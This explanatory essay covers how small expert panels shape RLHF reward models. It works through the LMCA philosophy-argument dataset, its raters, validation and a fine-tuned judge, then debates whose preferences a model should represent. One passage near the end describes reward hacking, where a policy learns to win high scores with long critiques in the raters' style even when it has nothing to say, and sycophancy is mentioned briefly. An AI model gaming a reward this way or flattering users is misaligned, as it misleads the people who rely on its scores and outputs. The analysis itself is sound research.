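# Reward Models Trained on Small Expert Panels: How Membership Shapes What Is Learned, and Whom the Model Should Serve

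## How ratings from a few experts become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns from human judgments to score the outputs of another AI model. Developers use the scores to train that other model, called the policy, or to pick the best of several outputs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early and influential example. Its appeal is that people can usually tell which of two answers is better long before they can write down what makes an answer good. The people who supply the judgments are called raters, and the set of raters behind a dataset is its panel.

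A program can often check a mathematics answer or a piece of code, and developers can train on the result. No program can check a philosophical argument, a reply to someone in distress or a short story, so the score depends on what raters preferred. Where the work calls for expertise, there may be only three or five raters, and a different three or five might have preferred something else. It therefore matters how much the panel's membership affects the scores. It also matters whose judgment the model is supposed to follow. That group, the model's constituency, may be the panel or a much larger public.

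### From judgments to scores

Raters mostly give judgments in one of two forms. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In a numerical rating, the rater scores a single response, say from 1 to 3. A developer can fit a reward model to the scores directly or turn them into comparisons, but a strict rater may give a 2 to a response that a generous rater would give a 3.

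Comparisons avoid that, and they seem to be easier to make. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, checked whether the two forms tell the same story. They took 736 pairs of arguments from a debate website, for which crowd workers had said which argument was more convincing, and looked up the ratings that three experts had given the same arguments. The more convincing argument tended to have the higher expert rating for overall quality, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The two forms evidently measure related things, though the match is loose, and the experts and the crowd were different people, so some of the looseness may come from them. (The study compared ratings and trained no reward model.)

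To get from comparisons to scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Only the gaps between scores have meaning, because adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

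The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer taken off and a new one put on that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\right)}\Big)$$

Here $y^+$ is the response the rater preferred and $y^-$ is the other one. Each term is close to zero when the model scores the preferred response far higher, and large when it scores the other response higher.

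The formula sums over comparisons without identifying who made them. Training one reward model on all the raters' judgments in this way is called pooling. Liu and colleagues note that pooling assumes all raters share a single underlying preference and differ only by noise. Pooling is good statistics if that assumption holds, but if the raters' preferences differ, the model still has to give each response one score, so the fitting procedure determines how their disagreement is resolved.

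Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that if the training procedure has unlimited comparisons and can assign any score to any response, it orders responses as a Borda count would. Under this eighteenth-century voting rule, a response ranks by how often a randomly drawn rater would prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. That favours answers nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that some raters love and others hate. In a real dataset, however, the draw is from the comparisons collected rather than from the raters, so someone who made half the comparisons accounts for half the draws.

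### Why the panels are small

Expert judgment is slow. The contractors who compared answers for *WebGPT* (2021), a system that looks things up on the web before answering, took about ten minutes per comparison. Short philosophical items took 5 to 15 minutes each in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). At ten minutes per judgment, getting three judgments on each of a thousand items takes 500 hours. Few people have the training to do this, and those who do have other work.

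Because there is no answer key, a developer can only test raters against one another or against the developer's own opinion. Either kind of test can shape the panel as much as recruitment did. If there were a key, the developer could hire many cheap raters, test them and keep the accurate ones.

### How membership gets into the reward

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) lists the decisions involved in building such a dataset: how many raters to hire and with what qualifications, whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected answers, how to word the instructions, how to validate the results and how to combine them. He notes that technical reports often justify these choices only in part or not at all. Through each of these choices, the panel's membership can influence the reward.

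Recruitment may affect the ratings a reward model learns from. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sought raters with a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. One vendor supplied the multilingual raters, and another supplied the rest. The multilingual raters' judgments clustered around "slightly better", while the other raters tended to call one response clearly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendor for the non-multilingual raters trained them, explicitly or implicitly, to give firmer judgments. They also say the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. The data can't separate the two explanations.

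Instructions matter because raters judge what they are told to judge. The same project told its programming raters to check whether code had enough comments and followed established style, so a reward model trained on their choices should learn to favor commented code whether or not the raters themselves preferred it. The wording can also change how strict the ratings are. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, had students use simplified definitions to rate arguments that experts had already rated. Where the experts had to decide whether a premise was worthy of belief, the students had to decide whether a reason could be true, which is a much easier standard to meet. The students gave high marks more often, but because both the raters and the wording had changed, it is unclear which was responsible.

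Some teams also screen ratings by agreement. Wang and colleagues had three to five raters judge each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. They kept the three judgments closest to each other. If those three were more than two points apart, they dropped the whole item because it was "overly subjective" or raters had missed something. The predecessor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), also kept the three closest of up to five ratings and removed raters who consistently disagreed with the others. By the end, about half of all its ratings had been removed.

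Dropping one rater matters little in those pools of a thousand or more, but it can matter a lot on a panel of experts. In a pilot for a corpus of argument-quality ratings, built for research on argumentation and not to train a reward model, seven researchers rated 20 online comments on fifteen qualities such as cogency and clarity. Their agreement was poor, with no quality scoring above 0.22 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Counting only the three researchers who agreed best on each quality raised the scores to between 0.23 and 0.60. Some of that rise is automatic, because seven people make 35 possible trios, and the best of 35 will seem to agree well on 20 comments even if all seven people are guessing.

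Three of the seven went on to rate the full corpus of 320 texts. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report that the three were chosen for their agreement in the pilot. The corpus's creators said they chose them for their availability, and that they had rewritten the guidelines before the full rating. The creators are presumably right about their own project, so the corpus shows what screening raters for agreement could do, but it is doubtful evidence that anyone did it. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues did screen their students' ratings this way. For the 163 arguments with more than three sets of ratings, they kept the three sets with the highest agreement.

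Selecting the raters who agree most with one another can exclude dissenting raters as well as careless ones, because both lower the agreement score. Suppose four of seven philosophers judge arguments by a strict standard and three by a lenient one. A search for the most consistent trio will probably return three people who share a standard. The reward model will then learn that standard from consistent ratings, and readers of the dataset won't be able to tell from the published agreement score that other panelists used a different one.

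### When one rater does most of the work

Unlike screening, differences in rating volume often arise without anyone deciding on them, because some people simply do more. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that about 20 crowd workers produced some 80% of the data for an early Anthropic assistant at the stage when the team chose whom to keep working with. The team gave every comparison in the dataset equal weight. Five contractors provided around half the data for *WebGPT*. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) cites both figures when criticizing what it calls "the tyranny of the crowdworker". Neither group was an expert panel, but small panels can be just as lopsided. One person gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings that Cooper and colleagues collected.

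A small example shows what this does to the reward. Three ethicists compare answers to moral questions, and in every pair one answer is direct and the other hedged. Of 1,000 comparisons the first ethicist makes 700, the second 200 and the third 100. The first always prefers the direct answer. The other two always prefer the hedged one. The questions are similar enough that the reward model learns a single gap $d$, the score of a direct answer minus that of a hedged one. The pooled loss is then

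$$\mathcal{L}(d) = 700\,\log\big(1+e^{-d}\big) + 300\,\log\big(1+e^{d}\big)$$

and it is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, that is, at $d = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. The model predicts that direct answers win 70% of the time and scores them higher.

If each ethicist instead gets one vote, the direct answer receives one vote in three, so $\sigma(d) = 1/3$ and $d = \ln(1/2) \approx -0.69$. The preference has reversed, although the same three people hold the same opinions. It can also reverse when raters don't always pick the same answer. If the first ethicist picks the direct answer 80% of the time and the others 30%, pooling gives it a 65% win rate ($d \approx 0.62$) and one vote each gives it 47% ($d \approx -0.13$).

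Theoretical work sometimes ignores the difference between weighting raters equally and weighting comparisons equally. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the pooled probability of a win as the plain average over raters, so each rater has equal weight. The loss in Halpern and colleagues' work is a sum over comparisons, so raters who make more comparisons have more influence. When raters judge similar items, the two approaches are guaranteed to match only if everyone makes the same number of comparisons. A developer who wants to weight raters equally can divide each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its rater made, provided the data identify the rater.

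Other choices would change the result again. If all three ethicists judged every pair and the developer recorded only the majority's verdict, the hedged answer would win every time. Halpern and colleagues show that taking majorities first amounts to a different voting rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. A developer who screened the panelists for agreement with one another would drop the first ethicist, along with 700 of the 1,000 comparisons.

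Collecting more data from the same people in the same proportions fixes none of this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes that strain on the job may shift what raters prefer, though it has no data on this yet. It notes that independent errors around a stable preference average out as judgments accumulate, while a persistent lean in one direction remains. This is true of any lean, including one that comes from who is on the panel. Ten thousand comparisons from the three ethicists would only estimate the 0.85 more precisely.

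### From scores to behaviour

Once the reward model exists, a developer can put it to work in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-N selection: the policy writes N responses and the reward model's favourite goes out. The other is to train the policy to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If training fully succeeds, the policy $\pi^*$ is the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ with its probabilities tilted by the score:

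$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and a stronger shift toward high-scoring responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on why trained models flatter their users, treats both methods as ways of shifting probability toward such responses, with $N$ and $\beta$ setting the strength. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Direct preference optimization, the best-known method of this kind, relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula, so the panel's make-up still affects what the policy learns.

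Because the score is in the exponent, if two reward models differ by $\delta$ in the score gap between the same two responses, the odds their policies give those responses differ by a factor of $e^{\beta\delta}$. A $\delta$ of 0.2 shifts a predicted win rate by at most five percentage points, but it changes the odds by a factor of 1.2 when $\beta$ is 1 and more than 7 when $\beta$ is 10.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The scores agreed closely early in training but later diverged, with the reward model not used for training giving lower scores. Because the researchers split the comparisons rather than the raters, both reward models could have learned from the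 same prolific crowd workers. Testing the effect of a change of panel would require training each reward model on comparisons from different raters.

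## The view that the expert panel is the right target

If different raters would have taught a reward model something different, one view holds that the developer should worry only if those raters would have judged better. The panel's members are chosen because they can tell good work from bad, not because they represent the public, just as people who check a proof are chosen because they can follow it. On this view, the model should learn to judge as the panel does.

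One reason to target the expert panel is that some judgments need skill that most people don't have. Another is that experts who disagree can talk, and often find that one of them made a mistake. A model may also learn so much from careful judgments that a few hundred are enough, which would make the slowness of expert rating bearable.

Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated arguments, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), is a good test case for these reasons. Its creators want models to reason better about questions such as how to govern AI, and for that they need a way to tell good reasoning from bad. They don't claim that a few philosophers should set the values of AI systems.

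### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

LMCA deals with what its creators call conceptual questions, such as whether humans have free will. These have no right answer that anyone can look up and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on them by arguing. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because experiments can settle it.

Experts on free will have disagreed for centuries, so a panel's conclusions would depend on its members, which seems to count against the panel view. Cooper and colleagues reply that it is easier to judge an argument than the conclusion it supports. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could object that our intuitions about cases like the trolley problem depend on more than consequences, or that the theory has problems when infinite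 amounts of good are at stake. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both objections are sensible, that the one about intuitions is more central, and that the one about infinity is easier to make rigorous. They can also agree that the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases. That last judgment requires knowing exactly what Alice wrote, so LMCA's raters always judge an argument against a particular text.

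Cooper and colleagues concede that they can't give much theoretical justification for this thesis. Instead, they point out that philosophers have settled few of the great debates, but both sides usually accept that certain arguments are important, and textbooks teach those arguments. This is suggestive, though textbook writers tend to have similar training too.

Each item in LMCA pairs a text that takes a position with a critique of it. In one text, the writer claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

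According to one critique, the argument fails because its first premise, that Aunt Dahlia has a certain moral belief, already contains an "ought". This critique is wrong, because the premise only states a fact about Aunt Dahlia, which someone who thinks all morality is nonsense could accept. A second critique is right that the moral claim is in the second premise, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave the wrong critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and gave the right one 0.95, 1 and 1.

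This example supports using experts. The wrong critique is short, clear and plausible, and Claude Opus 4, one of the leading models of 2025, gave it a score of 0.9. A rater in a hurry might do the same, and a reward model trained on a thousand such raters would learn a very precise estimate of the wrong answer.

### The rubric and the ranking loss

LMCA's raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Centrality is how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the proportion by which someone who had found the position compelling should lower their confidence in it, so a product of 0.25 means the critique refutes a quarter of the position. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true. Clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning, dead weight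 is how much of it contributes nothing, and "single issue" is whether it sticks to one point. For the overall score, raters start from strength times centrality and adjust for insight, precision, errors and padding.

The rubric also settles many questions on which experts might otherwise differ. Appeals to authority add nothing to strength, so a critique that only reports that most philosophers reject dualism gets a 0. If a position has two equally plausible readings and the critique refutes only one, it should get a very low score. Raters call a point "priced in" if anyone who held the position would obviously know it already, and they give it little or no credit. These rules are reasonable, but other experts could have chosen different ones. A teacher marking essays might well reward a student for refuting one of two plausible readings. Agreement among LMCA's raters therefore shows that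 people can apply this standard consistently, but not that experts in general share it.

When a critique depends on a claim about what is intuitive, the raters are supposed to combine their own intuition with a guess at what the average person would find intuitive, so the standard isn't purely their own.

To test a model, Cooper and colleagues ask it to score critiques and compare its ranking with the expert's. Take two critiques of the same position, with expert scores $r_i > r_j$ and model scores $\hat r_i$ and $\hat r_j$. The loss on that pair is

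$$\ell_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat r_i > \hat r_j \\ \tfrac{1}{2}(r_i - r_j) & \text{if } \hat r_i = \hat r_j \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if } \hat r_i < \hat r_j \end{cases}$$

They average this loss over the pairs for each position and then over positions. Cooper gave the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 0 and 1, so a model that ranks them the wrong way round has a loss of 1, the largest possible, and a model that ties them has a loss of 0.5. If her scores had been 0.43 and 0.45, the loss for the wrong order would be only 0.02, which makes sense because such a small gap may be noise. Only the order of the model's scores matters, so Opus 4, which gave the bad critique 0.9, would have had no loss on this pair if it had given the good one 0.95. On the first release, random guessing had an average loss of 0.173, and OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model tested, had 0.080.

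A ranking loss can't use positions with only one critique, and it ignores six of the seven dimensions. Cooper and colleagues therefore also measure how far apart two sets of ratings are. Half of this distance is the gap in overall scores. The other half is a weighted average of the gaps on the remaining dimensions, with the most weight on the product of strength and centrality. They use the product because two raters with the same opinion of a critique often divide it differently between the two scores. A distance of 0 means identical ratings, and 0.1 means that they differ by about a tenth of the scale on average. (If the human rater found the critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall score count.)

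### Who did the rating

The first release had 951 critiques, and Emery Cooper had rated 946 of them. Five other people had rated between 25 and 211 each. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version, which as of August 2026 had 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the arguments, and Caspar Oesterheld had rated those 16.

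Once each of the 1,461 arguments has one rating, only 679 ratings are left for cross-checking. At least 782 arguments, more than half, therefore have a single rating.

LMCA's panel is mostly one expert, Cooper, with colleagues checking part of her work. One careful person can apply the same standard throughout, whereas six people rating a sixth of the items each would apply slightly different standards. But relying on one person makes the colleagues' checks very important, because they are the main evidence that the ratings reflect more than her own judgment.

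For the first release, Cooper and colleagues compared three colleagues' ratings with the ones she first gave to the same critiques, and did the same for GPT-5:

| Colleague | Critiques also rated by Cooper | Colleague's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

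All three were closer to her than GPT-5 was. Part of the gap may come from how the team chose its material. It generated many critiques with AI models, had its best AI judges rate them, and added some that the judges disagreed on and some that they had rated highly, whether or not those ratings were right. That makes the dataset more useful for finding models' mistakes, but it also tends to make models look worse compared with people.

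### What discussion did to the ratings

To see whether experts can correct one another, the team ran a validation test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43, and Lukas Finnveden rated the first 23. Each gave their ratings before seeing anyone else's. The raters then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument itself, not just because others disagreed.

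Before the discussion, the experts' average distances from the final average rating ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's distance was 0.169. On the smaller set of critiques that everyone had rated, the experts' distances ranged from 0.064 to 0.149 before the discussion and from 0.044 to 0.065 after it, and GPT-5's was 0.153. On this set, at least one expert's first ratings were about as far from the final average as GPT-5's, though with so few critiques the margins of error are wide.

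The comparison also favours the people over GPT-5, because the final average is made of their ratings and none of GPT-5's. If four raters never changed their minds, each would supply a quarter of the average and so be a quarter closer to it than to the average of the other three. The comparisons with Cooper's first ratings are fairer, since her colleagues had no part in those.

It's harder to say why the raters converged. They may have found mistakes, or they may have worn each other down, and the distances would shrink either way. The best evidence that they found mistakes comes from something Cooper did before the meetings. Without having seen her colleagues' ratings, she went back over the vast majority of her own. She had the verdicts of AI judges to compare with, but the team's impression was that these helped much less than the second look itself. Her distance from the eventual average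 fell from 0.123 to 0.077, which is most of the way to where the group ended up. Her colleagues can't have pressured her into that, so much of her early distance probably came from slips she could find alone. (Some of it could still reflect her influence on them. She had rated far more critiques than anyone else, and if the others later moved toward her, the final average moved too.)

The causes of the disagreements mostly fit this account. Raters had often read a position or a critique differently, or had misjudged by eye how much of a critique was correct, a mistake that was usually easy to fix. But they also disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation, which seems more like a difference in standards.

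By the end, the vast majority of large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters, which is still a large gap on a scale from 0 to 1. More impressively, the raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. This is what Cooper and colleagues' thesis about arguments and conclusions predicts, although it is only one case.

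Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters read the text differently and went on finding each other's readings implausible.

Another critique responded to the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, since only active interference by others can do that. The critic compares a person born without legs to a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so the critic argues that it's odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, Kastner and Nguyen each gave it 0.70, and Oesterheld gave it 0.78. How convincing the comparison is depends a good deal on whether one already thinks of freedom as having options or as being left alone, which is the question in dispute. A model trained on Cooper's rating would learn that the critique is fairly weak, while a model trained on the average of the four ratings, 0.63, would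 learn that it is fairly strong.

The third concerned the position that the state should make every district's ethnic proportions match the country's, relocating households if necessary. The critic replies that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters disagreed about how far that point had already been taken into account, and their overall scores ranged from Oesterheld's 0.13 to Kastner's 0.70.

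Three out of 52 isn't many. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that raters' intuitions influenced their scores on arguments that appeal to intuition, and that those intuitions often correlate with the raters' views on the underlying question. They found that this caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation did, but they add that other raters might have produced different results.

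### Colleagues as checks on one another

That caveat matters because the raters had much in common. The four who rated all 52 critiques co-wrote the paper that introduced the dataset, and by August 2026 all four worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. People who have read the same arguments for years may come to find the same things intuitive, and discussion among them won't expose an intuition they all share. The dispute over freedom came to light because Cooper's intuition differed from the others'. If she had shared theirs, the four would have agreed, and the critique would have looked easy to rate.

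The team took several precautions that make it harder for raters to copy one another or favour a source, though these can't do much about a shared background. Raters don't see who or what wrote a critique, although the source was visible for some early ratings, and AI-written text is often easy to recognise anyway. First ratings are always independent, and the dataset keeps them when a rater later changes their mind. Cooper didn't know which critiques belonged to the validation test, though the other raters usually did.

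It would help if a second panel of philosophers, with different training, rated and discussed the same 52 critiques without contact with the first. If discussion mainly removes mistakes, the two panels should end up close together. If it mainly produces conformity, each panel will settle on its own consensus. The validation test had only one group, and its level of agreement may not carry over to other fields. Psychiatrists rating AI replies with a shared rubric, for example, have agreed poorly.

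A defender of the panel view can accept most of this. Biased experts are still worth following if they judge better than the alternatives, and any competent panel would give nearly the same scores on items like Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. The defender would say that the choice of panel matters for arguments like the one about freedom, and that those are rare. They were rare in the validation test, but it is hard to say how rare they are in the whole dataset, because most of its arguments have only one rating and so no recorded disagreement.

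### A judge trained on the ratings

In 2026 LMCA's creators tested whether a small amount of expert data can teach a model to judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how they fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized model with public weights, to predict the expert ratings. Nobody had used the resulting judge to train another model, so it wasn't yet a reward model in the full sense, but its creators hoped their method would lead to one.

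The judge reads a position and a critique and answers with a single digit from 0 to 9. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word or symbol, so the researchers could use the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities, $\sum_k k\,p(k)$, as the rating. The judge doesn't write out any reasoning. To train it on reasoning, the team would have needed experts to write down theirs, which is much more work than giving a score. The untrained Qwen model did only slightly worse without reasoning, with a ranking loss of 0.108 compared with 0.100 when it reasoned first.

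If the team had trained only on the average, the model could have cheated. It could predict a middling 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, which amounts to saying that a mediocre critique is either terrible or superb. The researchers instead spread each expert rating over the digits in a bell curve. With $\mu$ as the expert's rating on the digit scale and $\sigma$ as the width of the curve, the target $q$ and the loss are

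$$q(k) \propto e^{-(k-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q(k)\,\log p(k)$$

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the bell curve. A small error raises the loss much less than a large one, which suits uncertain ratings. Training uses neither pairwise comparisons nor the Bradley–Terry formula, so the judge learns how the rater uses the scale as well as what the rater prefers.

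The team divided the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a judge on each split for three passes through the training data. All five judges had a lower ranking loss on unseen critiques than the untrained model. They closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one of the splits, the team then trained for twelve passes. The loss there fell from 0.111 for the untrained model to 0.076 after three passes and 0.053 after twelve. The longer run used only 262 critiques, or between 22 and 66 hours of one expert's time at 5 to 15 minutes per critique.

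This strongly supports the claim that a small amount of careful data can achieve a lot. It is less clear what the judge learned, because the gains came mostly from recognising bad critiques. One test set had 58 AI-written critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or below. The untrained model scored 29% of them at 0.9 or above, while the trained judge scored none that high. The judge kept its advantage when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so it wasn't simply memorising phrases. It did less well on Mandarin translations, where two of the five trained judges were worse than the untrained model, but after twelve passes the Mandarin loss was nearly as low as the English loss.

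The choice of expert probably also matters least for bad critiques. Cooper and colleagues found that differences between raters near the ends of the scale usually had a clear cause, while in the middle two raters could differ by almost 0.3 without either finding a concrete reason. A judge trained on another panel's ratings would very likely have rejected most of the same bad critiques. Careful non-experts might have caught many of them too, but the experiment had no judge trained on non-experts' ratings, so it doesn't settle how much expertise the task needed. It also had no judge trained on another expert's ratings, which would have shown how much the original judge's scores reflect Cooper's taste.

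The obvious next step is to train a model to write arguments that the judge scores highly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* warns that a major challenge will probably be reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing better work. One such flaw may come from the panel. Cooper and colleagues wrote some of LMCA's critiques themselves, in a style they describe as distinct, and the long ones are almost always strong, while AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak. A judge could therefore learn to give high scores to long critiques in that style, and a model trained against it could learn to write that way even when it had nothing to say. The rewording test makes a preference for the style less likely, but a reworded critique may still be about as long as the original.

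### The ratings as a yardstick

LMCA is also already used as a benchmark. In the August 2026 account, Cooper and colleagues combine it with two other tests to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA counts for 60% of the index. ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent with one another, counts for 20%, and DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, counts for the other 20%. Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the DTBench questions and Cooper validated all of them, so the two people who did most of LMCA's rating also shaped a second part of the index. However, DTBench questions have correct answers, so there is less room for taste.

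Other organisations have started to use the ratings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports LMCA scores for leading models. The score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. For more than half the arguments, that average is a single person's rating. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to be risk-averse, used LMCA to check whether the training had affected the models' conceptual reasoning, and found little change. The choice of rater probably matters little for a before-and-after check like this, but it matters more when people use the scores to decide which model reasons best.

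The experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge wouldn't match them perfectly. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that a model giving the best possible ratings would score about 85 on LMCA. If it scored 100 on the other two tests, the highest possible score on the whole index would be about 91. The top model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

The estimate of 85 makes sense if the experts' disagreements are random, because no model can predict random errors. But some of the errors may be predictable. If Cooper reliably gives low marks to arguments like the one about the missing legs, a model could learn to do the same and score above 85 by imitating her more closely than a better philosopher would. Someone who wants the model to follow this particular panel would count that as a success, but someone who chose the panel for its skill would have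 to count it as a failure.

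## The view that the panel should stand in for a wider group

Another view holds that a panel's judgments should count only because they stand in for those of a larger group. Skill gives raters a claim to be right, but it is less clear that it gives them any right to decide for the millions of people who may talk to a model trained on their scores. The raters may be a sample of the larger group or delegates it has authorised. On this view, a panel of excellent judges has the wrong members if they differ from the group.

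### Why good judgment may not be enough

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, gives the best-known argument for this view. He asks how people who disagree could fairly choose principles for AI, instead of looking for the true moral theory to build into it. He doubts that any current theory is the whole truth, but his main argument would hold even if we found one that was. Reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live, and evidence and argument alone are unlikely to persuade them all to accept even a true theory. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who don't accept it, which Gabriel thinks could become a form of domination.

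People with different beliefs may find that they already accept the same principles on a limited subject, each for their own reasons, as many people do with human rights. The philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. They could also ask which principles they would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or they could discuss the principles and vote. A vote shows that people have endorsed the principles, and Gabriel thinks this makes the principles binding in a way that a good justification alone does not.

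A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient even if the operation goes perfectly. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI, using the philosopher Seth Lazar's idea of "automatic authorities", automated systems that have power over people because they largely determine what those people may know and have, and what their options are. The paper argues that anyone who treats such a system as legitimate merely because it is well aligned "mistakes performance for authorization".

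How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Gabriel allows that legitimacy may not be a concern for less powerful forms of AI. Researchers use the judge trained on LMCA's ratings to score critiques of philosophical positions, not to govern anyone. But if a developer used it to train a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, one philosopher's low opinion of the argument about the missing legs could affect what many people hear about poverty and freedom, and none of them had any say in choosing her.

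### Users, people affected, the profession and the public

If the panel is meant to represent a wider group, the developer must decide which group. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, says that anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's values has to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). For a reward model, the developer mostly makes these decisions by recruiting raters, designing the rating task and choosing how to pool the results.

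A chatbot that replies to people in emotional distress affects its users and also their partners and children. The relevant profession is therapists and psychiatrists, and the public includes many people who will never use the app but may have to pay for hospital care if it goes wrong. These groups could easily want different replies. A user might like the chatbot to take their side in a quarrel, while their partner might point out that it has heard only the user's account. A therapist might want it to question what the user says, and the public might want it to call for help sooner.

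Baum uses the example of a self-driving car. Passengers gain from speed, while nearly everyone else would be better off if the car went slower and polluted less. He cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. If a car learns its driving style only from its passengers, nobody else has a say in how it drives. The same is true of a chatbot that learns only from its users' ratings.

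Researchers don't agree on which group the panel should represent. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from everyone the system will affect, and add that small children and animals may need someone to speak for them. Halpern and colleagues write about generalising from the sampled raters to a broader population of users. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, insist that anyone who claims to represent human preferences must name a group, though they don't pick one themselves. Even within a single survey, the national average and the average for one age group are different targets.

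An expert panel is not necessarily a sample of its profession, though the two are easy to confuse. A developer that hires three psychiatrists as a sample of psychiatry should worry if all three trained at the same hospital. If it hires them because they are excellent, their shared training matters only if it makes their judgment worse. LMCA's four main raters would be a poor sample of philosophers, but their ratings were never presented as a poll of the profession.

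### Norms for a role

Counting preferences may be the wrong way to consult even the right group. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a role should negotiate and agree on its standards.

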